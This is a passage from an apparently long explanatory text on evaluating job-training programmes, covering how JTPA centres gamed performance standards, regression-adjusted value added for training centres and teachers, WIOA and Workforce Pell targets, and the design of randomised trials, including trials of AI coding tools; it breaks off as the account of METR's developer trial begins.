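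In Corpus Christi, Texas, staff seem instead to have favored applicants who were likely to earn less. It was the only center in the trial with reliable data on everyone who applied. Heckman, Smith and Taber (1996), whose study Barnow and Smith describe, predicted each applicant's earnings and gain from training, then compared the applicants who reached random assignment with those who did not. Those who reached it had clearly lower predicted earnings, and weak evidence suggested that they had more to gain. The researchers attributed this to a "social worker mentality" they had noticed in dealing with the staff, who wanted to help the people worst off. Some of the difference may have arisen because applicants who found jobs while they waited dropped out on their own.

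None of these studies shows whether the standards caused the selection. A center might prefer promising applicants for other reasons, such as pleasing local employers or politicians. Cragg (1995), in *Performance Incentives in Government Subcontracting*, addressed this by using a national survey of young people to compare states with stronger and weaker incentives. He measured the strength of a state's incentives mainly by how many standards a center had to meet to receive an award. He also had data on each person's work experience, which caseworkers could see but the federal adjustment for trainees' traits did not include.

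Inexperienced people were generally more likely to enter JTPA than experienced people, probably in part because they were more likely to apply. In states with low unemployment and weak incentives, they were 2.8 times as likely to enter. Where incentives were strong, the ratio fell to 2.3, which is consistent with cream skimming. But it rose from 2.9 to 3.3 in states that let centers appeal for allowances when they had unexpected difficulties. Cragg interprets this to mean that protection from bad luck made centers more willing to take risks on applicants. However, the same states had shown similar patterns of selection before 1983, under a program that paid no performance awards, so the appeals may not be the reason. He also found no detectable change in average cream skimming between that program and JTPA. The standards probably encouraged some cream skimming, but much of the gap between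 trainees and the eligible population would have existed without them.

### Choosing services that place people quickly

A center could also raise its score by changing the services it gave the people it enrolled. Job-search help costs little and can lead to a job within weeks, while a long course is expensive and delays employment. One of the original measures, spending per person placed, made long courses look even worse. Many people in the field, especially those who ran long courses, believed that this measure pushed centers toward quick job-search services. The Labor Department dropped it in program year 1990.

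Marschke (2002) predicted how each trainee in the JTPA trial would score on each performance measure, then examined whether trainees' services changed when the measures did. He could make this comparison because the centers were in different states and the measures changed during the study, so similar trainees entered under different incentives. According to Barnow and Smith, centers changed their mix of services in ways that raised their scores. Some of these changes made the program more efficient, and others made it less efficient.

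Carolyn Heinrich found that one center in Cook County, Illinois, passed the incentives on to its training providers. The center wrote performance targets into their contracts and often set them higher than its own targets, so that it could still meet its own if a few providers missed theirs. Managers and caseworkers tracked results throughout the year, and a provider's cost per placement affected whether it got another contract.

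Heinrich found that staff at this center favored promising applicants when enrolling people and assigning them to services. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) report in *Performance Standards and the Potential to Improve Government Performance* that the center also moved toward cheaper services that added less value, following changes in federal policy. Its budget was shrinking and it wanted to keep serving as many people as before, so the standards were probably only one cause of this shift.

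### Choosing when to record an exit

Centers could also improve their scores by choosing, within limits, the date on which a person officially left the program. The early measures counted people who had jobs on that date. In the program that preceded JTPA, auditors found people still listed as enrolled two or three years after their last contact with it. JTPA allowed 90 days of inactivity.

A center's best strategy also depended on the time of year, because the program year ran from July 1 to June 30 and some states paid nothing extra for exceeding a standard. For example, a center with a standard of 60% employed at exit might have recorded 100 exits by early June, 70 of them with jobs.

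1. During the year, the center records an exit as soon as a trainee finishes with a job. It keeps jobless trainees on its books for up to 90 days, in case they find one.
2. In June, it works out how many jobless exits it can afford. With 16 more, its rate would be 70 out of 116, or 60.3%.
3. It records 16 jobless exits before June 30. It still receives its full award, and those people cannot lower next year's rate.

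A center that had recorded 100 exits, 58 of them with jobs, would wait until July to record its remaining jobless trainees, which the 90-day limit allows if their training ended in April or later. It would also look for five more people with jobs to record in June, bringing it to 63 out of 105, or exactly 60%. If one of them was still in training, the center would have a reason to end the training early.

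Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke found this behavior in the records of the JTPA trial, in a series of studies that Barnow and Smith review. Exits clustered at the end of training for people with jobs and at the 90-day limit for people without jobs. These figures probably understate the practice, because a center could also delay the official end of training, for instance by sending a jobless trainee to a job club.

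Changing a recorded exit date does not necessarily affect anyone's training, so Courty and Marschke tested whether it did. They compared the program's impact at centers that waited longer to record exits with its impact at other centers, and its impact on people who exited in June with its impact on others. They also checked whether centers cut training short at the end of the program year. In all these analyses, the manipulation appeared to make the program less effective, by an amount that Barnow and Smith call "surprisingly large". But neither the centers that manipulated dates nor the people who left in June were selected at random. Centers that delayed exits may have been worse run in other ways, and people who were still officially enrolled in June may have been the ones whom training had helped least.

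Centers could also keep people out of their scores by delaying enrollment. Interviewers at 12 of the trial's centers spoke to people who had been assigned to the program but never formally enrolled. Of these, 53% had received some service, most often a referral to an employer for possible on-the-job training.

### What cream skimming cost

Cream skimming reduces a program's total impact only if the people passed over would have gained more than the people enrolled. The trial's subgroup results allow a rough estimate of the loss. Suppose a center raises its employment rate at exit by 10 percentage points purely by choosing different people. Anderson and colleagues attributed about that large an increase to all forms of selection in Tennessee. If impact varies with employment at exit as it did across the trial's subgroups, the average impact on women's earnings over 18 months would fall by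 $12, with a 95% interval from a loss of about $200 to a gain of about $170. For men, it would rise by $254, with an interval from a loss of about $20 to a gain of about $520.

For comparison, most women gained around $800 over the same period, assuming training did not change how they ranked by earnings. Cream skimming therefore probably did little harm among women and may have helped slightly among men, though the range of estimates includes a loss of a quarter of women's gains. The calculation also relies on people who got into the program, and those the centers turned away might have gained more or less than the trial suggests. Barnow and Smith similarly conclude from seven studies of several programs that cream skimming probably neither helped nor harmed efficiency much.

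The average could hide losses in particular groups. Women on AFDC gained more from JTPA than other women, so excluding them would have reduced the program's overall impact. The evidence on whether centers excluded them is mixed. Women on AFDC were slightly overrepresented among trainees in Tennessee, but at Heckman and Smith's four centers they were less likely to apply and be accepted than similar women who received only food stamps.

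A center that passed over the neediest applicants treated them unfairly and failed part of the task Congress had set it, even if its average impact was high. Evidence about impact doesn't show how much weight this failure deserves.

### The case for standards

The states and local agencies that ran JTPA had their own aims. A state might want to support its community colleges, and a mayor might prefer to give many voters a little training than fewer people enough. Standards gave these agencies a common goal without detailed rules for reaching it. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) describes the usual argument for this approach, that local staff know their own area and can use that knowledge if officials judge them by results.

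The JTPA trial cost over $21 million by one estimate and covered only 16 centers, so relying on trials would have left most centers without any check. A center with a placement rate far below its neighbors' may have a problem worth investigating this year, even if the rate is a poor estimate of its impact.

Standards may also make people work harder, as Burgess and colleagues found in small teams at British job offices. The government rewarded whole offices for placing people in jobs and gave more points for people who were harder to place. Because every client received the same service, Barnow and Smith interpret a rise in points as greater efficiency, as long as the points reflected how hard each placement was. Small offices probably responded best because colleagues there could see who was not contributing. JTPA centers also received group rewards, but mostly as larger training budgets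 instead of higher pay, so the British result may not apply to them.

After accounting for work experience, Cragg estimated that trainees' annual earnings rose by $1,100 to $2,700 more in US states with strong incentives than in those with weak ones. In his simulations, this benefit outweighed the harm from cream skimming. But the earnings difference was not statistically significant, and it is based on changes in earnings from before to after training, which don't measure the impact of training.

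### Attempted repairs

Federal officials noticed many of these practices and changed the rules. In 1992 the Labor Department required centers to enroll people once staff had formally assessed them, and to count them once they received any substantial service, including job-search help. This removed the easiest way for centers to enroll only people who succeeded.

The switch to measures taken about three months after exit made the exit date harder to exploit. Courty and Marschke interviewed administrators at 11 of the trial's centers about the change, and most said that caseworkers had begun tracking clients until the follow-up date. Some centers offered child care, transportation or clothing allowances during those months, and caseworkers urged employers to keep clients on until the third month. Administrators said they did not contact clients again after that. The extra help may have been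 useful, but its timing suggests that the centers provided it to raise their scores.

Courty and Marschke see this history as a cycle in which officials introduce a measure, local managers learn to exploit it, and officials eventually find out and revise it. Managers have the advantage because they work with the program every day. On this view, an agency that introduces a performance measure should expect to monitor and revise it for years.

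The 65% quota for hard-to-serve people covered those who had a barrier to work in addition to poverty, such as having dropped out of school or having a criminal record. A quota addresses fairness directly, but it raises the program's impact only if the people it favors gain more from training than others do. Centers can also still cream skim within each category, for example by filling the quota with the dropouts who have the most work experience.

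A quota can also conflict with the standards, because a center could lose its award for doing what Congress had asked. Anderson and colleagues estimated that serving only dropouts would have cut Tennessee's placement rate by 13 points. They argued that lawmakers who want centers to serve needier people should lower the placement standards to match.

When the Workforce Investment Act of 1998 took effect in 2000, federal and state officials began to negotiate targets and stopped using the statistical model that had adjusted them for local conditions and trainees' traits. A working group of practitioners had advised keeping the model. People involved told Barnow and Smith that the department wanted to show that the new program was different, and that states had complained about the burden of collecting data. Without the adjustment, a center's target no longer fell when it enrolled people with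 poor prospects.

Centers seem to have responded by registering fewer people. A brief survey by the department's Chicago office found that registrations were half the JTPA level. The difficulties of starting a new program may have caused some of the drop, but the survey also found local agencies reluctant to register people who might hurt their results. The GAO surveyed all 50 states in 2002 and reported that "the need to meet performance levels may be the driving factor" in who received services. Under the new law, anyone could get basic job-search help, so an agency could once again assist people first and decide later whether to count them. Congress restored the statistical adjustment of targets when it replaced the law in 2014.

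## Estimating value added by statistical adjustment

Randomized trials at every training center would cost too much, but agencies usually have records on the people each center enrolled. With regression adjustment, evaluators use these records to predict outcomes for a center's trainees, then credit the center with the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. Some school districts rate teachers this way, and U.S. workforce law requires a version of this method when officials set targets for states.

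### The procedure

An analyst who wants to compare providers, such as training centers or teachers, takes four steps.

1. Choose traits that were fixed before the program began, such as schooling, age and past earnings.
2. Estimate from all providers' records how each trait is related to the outcome, and use the result to predict each person's outcome.
3. Subtract the predicted outcome from the actual one, which gives the person's residual, and average the residuals at each provider.
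4. Shrink each provider's average toward the overall mean, by more if the provider has few cases.

In symbols, the estimated value added of provider j is

Vⱼ = wⱼ × average of (Yᵢ − a − b₁X₁ᵢ − b₂X₂ᵢ − …) over the provider's cases.

Yᵢ is the outcome of person i, and X₁ᵢ, X₂ᵢ and so on are that person's traits. Each b is the change in the outcome that goes with a one-unit change in the trait, and a is a constant that makes the residuals average zero across all providers. The weight wⱼ lies between 0 and 1:

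wⱼ = σ²ᵥ ÷ (σ²ᵥ + σ²ₑ ÷ nⱼ).

Here σ²ᵥ is the variance of the true differences between providers, σ²ₑ is the variance of residuals among people at the same provider, and nⱼ is the number of cases at provider j.

The weight w adjusts for luck. Suppose the true differences between centers have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and about half of all trainees find work. At a center with 50 trainees, chance moves the average by about 7 points in a typical year, so w is about 0.33. If that center's trainees do 10 points better than predicted, it gets credit for 3.3 points. A center with 500 trainees and the same result gets credit for 8.3. Shrinking doesn't correct a prediction that is too low for everyone at a center, however many trainees it has.

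Everyone in these records took part in the program, so the prediction is how similar people fare at an average provider, not how they would fare without the program. Centers A and B from the earlier example have impacts of 5 and 15 points, which average 10. If they were the only two centers, were the same size, and were adjusted perfectly, A would score −5 points and B +5. They would get the same scores if their true impacts were −5 and 5. So adjustment can rank providers, but it cannot show whether the program as a whole does any good.

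### The two centers, adjusted

Suppose the records for A and B contain one useful trait, whether a trainee finished high school.

| | Center A | Center B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trainees with a diploma | 75% | 25% |
| Employed afterwards, with a diploma | 72.5% | 67.5% |
| Employed afterwards, without a diploma | 42.5% | 37.5% |
| Employed afterwards, everyone | 65% | 45% |

At either center, graduates are 30 points more likely to have a job. A has 50 points more graduates, so diplomas account for 15 points of its 20-point lead, and A remains ahead by 5. This is the wrong ranking, since B's impact is 10 points higher. Diplomas explain only half of the 30-point gap in Y0. The other 15 points come from something the records leave out, such as recent work experience, and the adjustment counts them as A's achievement:

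adjusted gap = gap in impact + unexplained gap in Y0 = −10 + 15 = 5.

Recorded traits would have to explain 20 of the 30 points, or two-thirds, for the centers to tie, and more than that for B to rank higher. The analyst cannot tell from the file what share the traits explain, because nobody observes the trainees' Y0.

They cannot learn this from the model's R² either. In this example, diplomas account for only about a tenth of the variation in who found work, yet they explain half of the gap between the centers. Critics of adjusted standards have often pointed to low R² values. Barnow (2011) replies in *Lessons from the WIA Performance Measures* that a low R² means that the model predicts overall outcomes poorly, but that its estimates for particular traits may still be reliable.

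The result also depends on how the analyst estimates b. Comparing graduates with dropouts at the same center gives the correct figure of 30 points. Pooling the two centers (again of equal size) gives 32.5, because most graduates went to A, where everyone did slightly better. If A's remaining 5-point lead came from better training, the pooled estimate would remove a quarter of it. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, avoid this problem by estimating the effects of students' traits from comparisons only among students of the same teacher. This method does not work for conditions that everyone at a center shares, such as local unemployment. An analyst has to estimate the effect of those conditions by comparing centers or years, and may mistake some of the centers' quality for the effect of the local economy.

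### When adjustment brings a score closer to impact

Schochet and Fortson (2014), in *When Do Regression-Adjusted Performance Measures Track Longer-Term Program Impacts?*, developed a statistical model of when adjustment helps. They applied the model to Job Corps and attributed the failure of adjusted ratings there mainly to unrecorded differences between centers and the weak link between the ratings and later outcomes.

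A simplified calculation shows how much depends on the recorded traits. Treat a center's score as the sum of the part of Y0 that recorded traits predict, the rest of Y0, and the impact. Suppose these vary independently across centers, with standard deviations of 10, 5 and 5 points. The raw score then has a correlation with impact of

5 ÷ √(10² + 5² + 5²) = 0.41.

Removing the predictable part of Y0 raises the correlation to 5 ÷ √(5² + 5²), or 0.71. But if the predictable part has a standard deviation of 5 and the rest of Y0 has one of 10, the same adjustment raises the correlation only from 0.41 to 0.45.

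Adjustment therefore needs traits that predict what would have happened without the program. Fortson and Schochet (2011) used a control group to check this. Traits from the trial's entry survey, together with local conditions, accounted for 55% of the variation between centers in the control group's 1998 earnings, or 46% after a correction for the number of variables in the model. With the program's ordinary intake form instead, the share was 58% before the correction and 9% after it. A model with dozens of traits and only 100 centers can fit the data closely by chance, and the form that Job Corps actually used probably predicted these earnings poorly.

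Centers must also differ in the recorded traits, or there is little to adjust for. In Job Corps they differed only modestly.

The score must also measure the right outcome. Suppose a center's impact on early employment has a correlation of only 0.2 with its impact on later earnings, and the score is related to the later impact only through the early one. The well-adjusted score above, which has a correlation of 0.71 with the impact on early employment, would then have a correlation of about 0.14 with the impact on later earnings. Better data on trainees' backgrounds would barely improve that.

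The calculation also assumes that a center's impact is unrelated to its students' recorded traits. If the best centers attract the most promising applicants, a model fitted to center averages will attribute some of those centers' impact to their students' traits and subtract it. The Job Corps adjustment could have made this error, because Fortson and Schochet had ratings only for whole centers and could not compare students within them.

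### Adjusting for too little or too much

The error in the two-center example came from leaving out a trait that affects outcomes. Work experience was such a trait under JTPA, so a center that picked experienced applicants from among people with the same recorded traits still got credit for their better prospects.

Adding a trait to the model usually reduces this kind of error, but it can also increase it. For example, leaving school early might lower the prospects of center C's trainees by 10 points relative to the average, while their unusual determination to find work raises them by 10. The two differences cancel out, so C's raw score is fair. If the analyst adjusts for schooling but has no measure of determination, the adjusted score overstates C's impact by 10 points.

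The opposite error is to adjust for something that the program changed. Suppose 10 of center B's 15 points of impact come from helping trainees earn a certificate that employers want. A model that includes certificates held at exit will predict good outcomes for B's trainees, so B will lose credit for those 10 points. The same error can occur when analysts adjust votes on AI answers for style, since a clear layout may be part of what makes an answer useful.

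It is not always obvious which facts a program could have changed. Fortson and Schochet matched students to local economic conditions by their zip code at application. The zip code at exit might have described a student's job market better, but Job Corps could have influenced where students moved. If a center helped a student move to a town with more jobs, adjusting for the new address would have raised the student's predicted outcome and lowered the center's rating.

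Analysts also have to decide whether to adjust for features of the provider. Private companies ran some Job Corps centers and federal agencies ran others. Adjusting for operator type would have compared private centers only with one another and hidden any general difference in quality between private and federal centers. Fortson and Schochet left operator type, center size and region out of their main ratings because the Labor Department might want to hold all centers to the same standard.

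### Teachers' value added

Researchers have tested this method most thoroughly on teachers, because many school districts test the same students every year. Chetty and colleagues used more than 18 million test scores from 2.5 million students in grades 3 to 8 in a large American city between 1989 and 2009. They predicted each student's score from earlier scores, demographic traits, and the averages of the student's class and school. They rated each teacher for a given year using the average differences between actual and predicted scores in the classes that teacher taught in other years. They left out the given year so that one lucky class could not raise both the rating and the result that the rating was supposed to predict.

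They estimate that a teacher one standard deviation better than average raises students' scores by about 0.14 standard deviations in math and 0.10 in English. To define forecast bias in the ratings, they imagine assigning students to teachers at random. If the students of a teacher rated one point higher would then score λ points higher on average, the forecast bias is 1 − λ. With a bias of 40%, a 10-point difference in ratings would correspond to an average difference of only 6 points in scores.

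Chetty and colleagues estimated this bias in two ways. First, they looked for traits that the model had missed. They linked the school records to tax data on parents' income, savings and age, and checked whether highly rated teachers had students whose parents' traits predicted higher scores. Richer parents' children had slightly better teachers, but parents' traits were unrelated to the ratings once the model controlled for the previous year's scores.

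The other test used staff turnover, which can reveal bias from unrecorded traits. Suppose a school has three fourth-grade classes of equal size, and an average teacher replaces one rated 0.3 standard deviations above average. If the ratings are unbiased, the next group of fourth graders should score 0.1 standard deviations lower on average. If the average falls by only 0.06, the forecast bias is 40%. This works as long as the mix of students does not change when the teacher does, and few parents are likely to switch schools immediately because one teacher leaves.

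| What the researchers tested | Forecast bias |
|---|---|
| Full model, bias from leaving out parents' traits | At most 0.3% |
| Full model, bias from leaving out scores from two years earlier | At most 2.6% |
| Full model, turnover test | 2.6%, with an upper limit of 9.1% |
| Model with only the student's own earlier scores, turnover test | 5%, not clearly different from zero |
| Models without earlier scores, turnover test | More than 40% |

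Earlier test scores accounted for most of the adjustment for differences among teachers' students. Without them, the ratings gave teachers a good deal of credit for the students they happened to have.

The economist Jesse Rothstein has disputed such ratings twice. In 2010 he showed that students with similar past gains tended to end up in the same classrooms, and warned that sorting on unrecorded traits could cause substantial bias. Chetty and colleagues found the same grouping in their data, but it caused very little forecast bias. Their conclusion agrees with experiments that randomly assigned students to teachers, and with a turnover test in Los Angeles by Kane, Staiger and Bacher-Hicks (2014). Researchers have also used school lotteries to check ratings of whole schools.

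Rothstein (2017) then reproduced the main results with data from North Carolina but challenged the turnover test. When better-rated teachers arrived, their incoming students also tended to have higher scores from the year before, which the new teachers could not have caused. After allowing for this, he estimated that the variance of the bias was perhaps 10% to 35% of the variance of teachers' true effects. The typical bias would then be about a third to three-fifths as large as the typical true difference between a teacher and the average. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2021) respond to Rothstein in *The Long-Term Impacts of Teachers*, an online collection of their work that includes a note on this test. They argue that the pattern arises largely because the ratings draw on some of the same test data as the students' earlier scores.

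If Rothstein is right, true effects still vary three to ten times as much as the bias does, so the ratings contain information about teachers' impact. But errors of that size would matter to a teacher whose job depended on the rating. Forecast bias can also be close to zero while some teachers' ratings are wrong, because it measures only how well the ratings predict on average. Chetty and colleagues add that the ratings could become less informative once schools attach high stakes to them and teachers respond.

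Job training lacks several advantages that schools have. A student's score from the previous year measures nearly the same thing as the outcome, before the teacher had any influence. The closest equivalent for a trainee is past earnings, but people often enter training just after an unusual fall in earnings, and many Job Corps students had hardly worked. Sorting is also limited within schools. About 85% of the variation in teachers' value added was between teachers at the same school, and parents mostly choose schools rather than teachers, but a training center can choose its own trainees. The teacher studies also tested ratings against the same kind of outcome that the ratings used, while the Job Corps study compared early results with earnings years later.

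### Adjusted targets in workforce law

The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014, which now governs federal job training, applies statistical adjustment to performance targets. States negotiate targets for six core programs on up to six indicators, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *TEGL 11-19, Change 2*. One indicator is the share of participants employed in the second quarter after they leave the program. The law requires officials to account for participants' characteristics and the local labor market, and the U.S. Department of Labor's *WIOA Performance Negotiations Resources* describes a statistical model that does this.

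Before the program year, state and federal officials use the model's predictions to help negotiate the state's target. After the year, under a regulation reproduced by FindLaw, officials rerun the model with the actual economic conditions and the people the state served, and revise the target. Suppose a state agrees to a target of 70% employed and then enrolls more people with serious barriers to work. If the model's prediction falls by 4 percentage points, the target drops to 66%. If the state instead enrolls more people with good prospects, or the economy improves, the target rises.

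Statistical adjustment removes much of the reward for cream skimming on traits that the model includes. Illinois workNet's *Policy Chapters and Sections* (2022) gives this as the reason for also applying a model to local areas, which might otherwise avoid people with several barriers to employment. Programs can still gain by choosing people on unrecorded traits.

The difference between a state's result and its revised target resembles the average residual in the procedure above, but it is not a pure estimate of value added. The Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development's *Setting Negotiated and Adjusted Levels of Performance*, in force since August 2026, lists the model as one of several factors in the negotiation, along with other states' targets and the aim of continuous improvement. A state may therefore miss its target because it negotiated poorly or accepted an ambitious goal.

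Barnow reviews arguments for and against adjusting targets. One objection is that lower targets for places with poorer participants may lead officials to expect less for those participants, much as lower reading standards might for schools in poor areas. A government could instead set one standard for everyone and give more money to the places with the harder task. In favor of adjustment, he notes that it accounts for conditions managers cannot control, and that adjusted results are closer to value added than raw ones. He recommends using models to inform negotiations, as Washington State did with its local targets under the previous law.

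Adjustment also gives local agencies a reason to exaggerate their clients' problems, as Borden (2011) points out in *The Challenges of Measuring Performance*. An agency that records more of its clients as having poor work histories gets a lower target for the same people. Borden therefore argues that adjusted targets make it even more important to check the data that agencies report.

### The earnings test for short Pell programs

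A newer federal rule uses the term "value-added earnings" for something quite different. Pell Grants help low-income students pay for college, and a law of July 2025 extended them to job-training courses that last at least 8 but less than 15 weeks. Such a course must pass an earnings test, which the U.S. Department of Education's *Accountability in Higher Education and Access Through Demand-Driven Workforce Pell* (2026) sets out:

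value-added earnings = adjusted median earnings of completers − 150% of the federal poverty guideline for one person.

The course's published tuition and fees may not exceed this figure, and a course with a figure of zero or less loses eligibility. The department adjusts median earnings for regional price levels unless more than half of the students live outside the college's state. The adjustment does not account for students' schooling, work history or previous earnings. The department also decided against an interim version of the test for the first years, according to Presidents Forum's *Workforce Pell Final Rule* (2026).

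The formula in effect assumes that every student would have earned 150% of the poverty guideline without the course. Suppose that amount is $24,000, and consider two imaginary courses.

| | Course P | Course Q |
|---|---|---|
| Median earnings after the course | $35,000 | $23,000 |
| What the same people would have earned without it | $34,000 | $12,000 |
| Impact | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Official value-added earnings | $11,000 | −$1,000 |

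Course P may charge up to $11,000 for a gain of $1,000 a year, while course Q loses its funding even though it nearly doubles its students' earnings. Calculating value-added earnings subtracts the same amount from every course's adjusted median earnings in a given year, so both measures rank courses in the same order. A college could raise its figure by recruiting people who already earn well.

The test is still useful because it shows whether a typical graduate with a job earns more than a modest minimum, and it limits what a college can charge when graduates earn little. A student deciding whether they could live on the pay after a course would want to know both. But the New Mexico Higher Education Department's *Workforce Pell Grant Final Rule Fact Sheet* presents the test as one of the standards that direct money to programs that "truly benefit their students", and the figure cannot show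 whether a program does.

The calculation also covers only grant recipients who completed the course and are working. People who dropped out or found no job do not lower the median, although separate requirements for completion and job placement limit how many of them a course can have. Counting only people with jobs can even penalize a course for helping people find work. If 20 people who would otherwise have had no job get low-paid work because of the course, they enter the calculation and can lower the median.

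## Estimating value added by experiment

The earnings test for short Pell programs assumes a figure for what students would have earned without a course, and statistical adjustment predicts it from incomplete records. In a randomized trial, the control group's average outcome estimates the treatment group's average Y0, including the part due to unrecorded traits. But what the result means depends on several choices that designers have to make before the trial starts.

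### The alternative, the unit and the point of randomization

A program's measured impact depends on what the control group can use instead. The JTPA trial kept its controls out of JTPA but left them free to train elsewhere, so it compared the program with whatever else was available locally. Similarly, an AI tool will have a different impact when compared with no AI than when compared with last year's model. A firm deciding whether to upgrade needs a comparison with the model it already has.

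Evaluators can then randomly assign single cases, such as tasks, or whole users, teams or sites. Randomizing tasks requires the fewest people, because each person works under both conditions and differences between people largely cancel out. The comparison becomes unreliable when one task affects another, for example when a programmer learns a technique from an AI tool on Monday and uses it on Tuesday's AI-free task.

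Effects can also spread to colleagues. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry through to the amount of software the firms produced. With AI agents, code review became a bottleneck because reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. A trial that gave agents to individual programmers could count their extra code and miss the extra work for reviewers. If some of those reviewers were in the control group and fell behind on their own coding, the trial would also overstate the increase in code. Randomizing whole teams avoids this as long as teams review their own code.

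The unit of randomization can also be smaller than a task. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) randomize at decision points within an AI agent's run. Each time a customer-service agent proposes an action, such as canceling an order, they randomize whether a reviewer checks it first, so one run can supply many random assignments. But an early review can change what the agent does next, including how many later actions there are to review. The effect of one review therefore depends on how later actions are handled, and adding up the separate effects does not generally give the effect of reviewing every cancellation.

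The number of people who drop out between assignment and treatment depends on when the trial randomizes them. The JTPA trial randomized people at the center's office, after staff had recommended services but before training began, because this was cheaper and disrupted the centers less. Some courses did not start until the next quarter or semester, and in the meantime applicants found jobs or lost interest. *The Sensitivity of Experimental Impact Estimates* (Heckman and Smith, 2000) reports that around 40% of the treatment group never enrolled. Randomizing on the first day of class would have prevented most of this, but the trial would have missed the effect of any help people received before that day.

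People who leave before random assignment are missing from both groups, so the comparison stays fair but applies to a narrower population. If people disappear from the data after assignment, the groups may no longer be alike, so evaluators try to follow everyone and count each person in the group they were randomly assigned to.

### The outcome and its date

Even in a trial, an evaluator who measures several outcomes can report the most flattering one. Specifying in advance the main outcome and when it will be measured guards against this.

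The JTPA trial shows how much this choice can matter. The program appeared to reduce young men's first-year earnings by $555 when they reported their own earnings, but by only $240 in state unemployment insurance records. The trial's two official reports used different earnings measures and slightly different samples. For young women whom staff had recommended for classroom training, the estimated impact over 18 months was a loss of $792 in the first report and a gain of $174 in the second.

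The date of measurement can change what a trial compares. Controls could enter JTPA after 18 months, and the GAO later followed the trial's participants for five years. The GAO's study therefore compared people who could enroll at once with people who had to wait.

Developers of AI tools that predict risk often report accuracy as the outcome. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, argue that evaluators should instead measure whether the tools change decisions and what happens to people afterwards. Schools use such tools to identify students likely to drop out, but a correct prediction helps a student only if somebody acts on it and the action works. Some sites have documented higher graduation rates, while other districts found little or no effect.

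### How many cases a trial needs

A trial must be large enough to distinguish a real effect from luck. With two groups of equal size, the number of cases needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d².

Here d is the smallest effect the evaluator wants to detect, and s² is the variance of the outcome within a group. The 1.96 limits false positives to 5% when the true effect is zero. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result when the true effect is d.

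Suppose that 50% of people would find work without a program and 55% would with it. A yes-or-no outcome has a variance of 0.25 at 50% and barely less at 55%, so

n = 2 × 7.85 × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² = 1,570.

The trial needs about 1,570 people in each group, or 3,140 in all, to detect a 5-point rise. Detecting a rise half as large takes four times as many people. If only 60% of the treatment group enrolls, a 5-point effect on enrollees becomes a 3-point difference between the groups, and the trial needs about 4,360 people in each.

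Randomizing teams raises the required sample size again, because teammates tend to have similar outcomes. The sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is team size and ρ is the correlation between teammates' outcomes. With teams of 20 and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, and each group needs about 153 teams.

Grading training centers by experiment would take too many people, which is why nobody does it. A trial of 3,140 people at each of JTPA's roughly 620 centers would have needed nearly two million people, far more than the program served in a year. Detecting a 5-point difference between two centers' impacts takes twice as many people at each center, because both impacts are uncertain.

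A trial with thousands of people can also have too few sites. The organizers of the JTPA trial had to approach more than 200 centers to find 16 that would take part, and 15 of those randomized young people. To see how much the choice of centers mattered, Heckman and Smith drew 100,000 random sets of 15 from these centers, allowing repeats. The estimated impact on young women's earnings was negative in 70% of the sets. For young men it was negative in 98%, but statistically significant at the 5% level in only 53%. Some of this variation is chance error within centers, which had an average of only 117 young men and 153 young women in the trial. Congress had cut JTPA's youth funding from $540 million to $110 million in response to the trial's estimates.

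### Dropout and substitution in the JTPA trial

People who never enrolled diluted the JTPA trial's treatment group. The difference between the two groups' average outcomes is

share enrolled × effect on enrollees + share not enrolled × effect on the rest.

If assignment to the treatment group had no effect on people who never enrolled, the second term is zero, and dividing the difference by the share enrolled gives the average effect on enrollees. *Accounting for Dropouts in Evaluations of Social Programs* (Heckman, Smith and Taber, 1998) applies this method to adults' earnings over the first 18 months. Its sample differs slightly from the one in the subgroup analysis, so the enrollment rates also differ slightly. Standard errors are in parentheses.

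| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment group's average earnings | $13,096 | $8,262 |
| Control group's average earnings | $12,530 | $7,471 |
| Difference | $566 (371) | $791 (224) |
| Share of treatment group enrolled | 63% | 66% |
| Estimated effect on enrollees | $902 (591) | $1,200 (339) |

Division increases the estimate and its standard error by the same factor, so it makes the estimate no more certain. The men's effect is about 1.5 standard errors from zero both before and after division.

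Comparing the enrollees with the whole control group would undo the randomization, because enrollees are a selected part of the treatment group and the controls include people who would have dropped out. This comparison gives $1,108 for men and $954 for women. If the first method is right, one of these estimates is too high and the other too low.

The assumption behind the division was not quite true in this trial, because about half of the people who never enrolled had received some service, according to the interviews at 12 centers. If those services raised non-enrollees' earnings by an average of $150, the estimated effect on the men who enrolled falls from $902 to $813. (Heckman and colleagues print $990, but their table appears to add the $89 correction that their equation subtracts.) The correction is modest because the services were mostly minor. Even when the assumption holds, the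 result applies only to people who enrolled, and those who dropped out might have gained more or less from the full program.

Substitution also diluted the comparison, because some controls got training elsewhere. Among young men whom staff had recommended for classroom training, 55% of the treatment group received some within 18 months, but so did about 35% of the controls. For young women the shares were 59% and 40%.

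Suppose that training raises everyone's chance of employment by 10 percentage points, and that 60% of the treatment group and 35% of the control group get trained. The groups' employment rates will differ by only 2.5 points. An official deciding whether to keep funding this program alongside its competitors needs that difference. To find out whether training itself works, we divide the difference by the 25-point gap in training, which gives the 10-point effect. Heckman, Hohmann and colleagues (2000), in *Substitution and Dropout Bias in Social Experiments*, warn against confusing the two estimates, since a program may be no better than its close substitutes even if all of them work.

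Dividing the estimated gain by the gap in training assumes that other providers' courses are as good as the program's. It also assumes either that everyone gains the same amount or that people do not choose training based on how much they will gain. Under these assumptions, the estimated gain for young men in classroom training rises from $334 to $1,883 over a year, with a standard error of $2,877. If each hour of training, rather than each course, has the same effect, the estimate is $693. We cannot determine from the trial's random assignment which figure is right.

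### Software developers with and without AI

METR's trials of AI coding tools had a harder problem, because participants could choose which tasks to include. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, and the developers recorded how long each one took. METR paid them $150 an hour.

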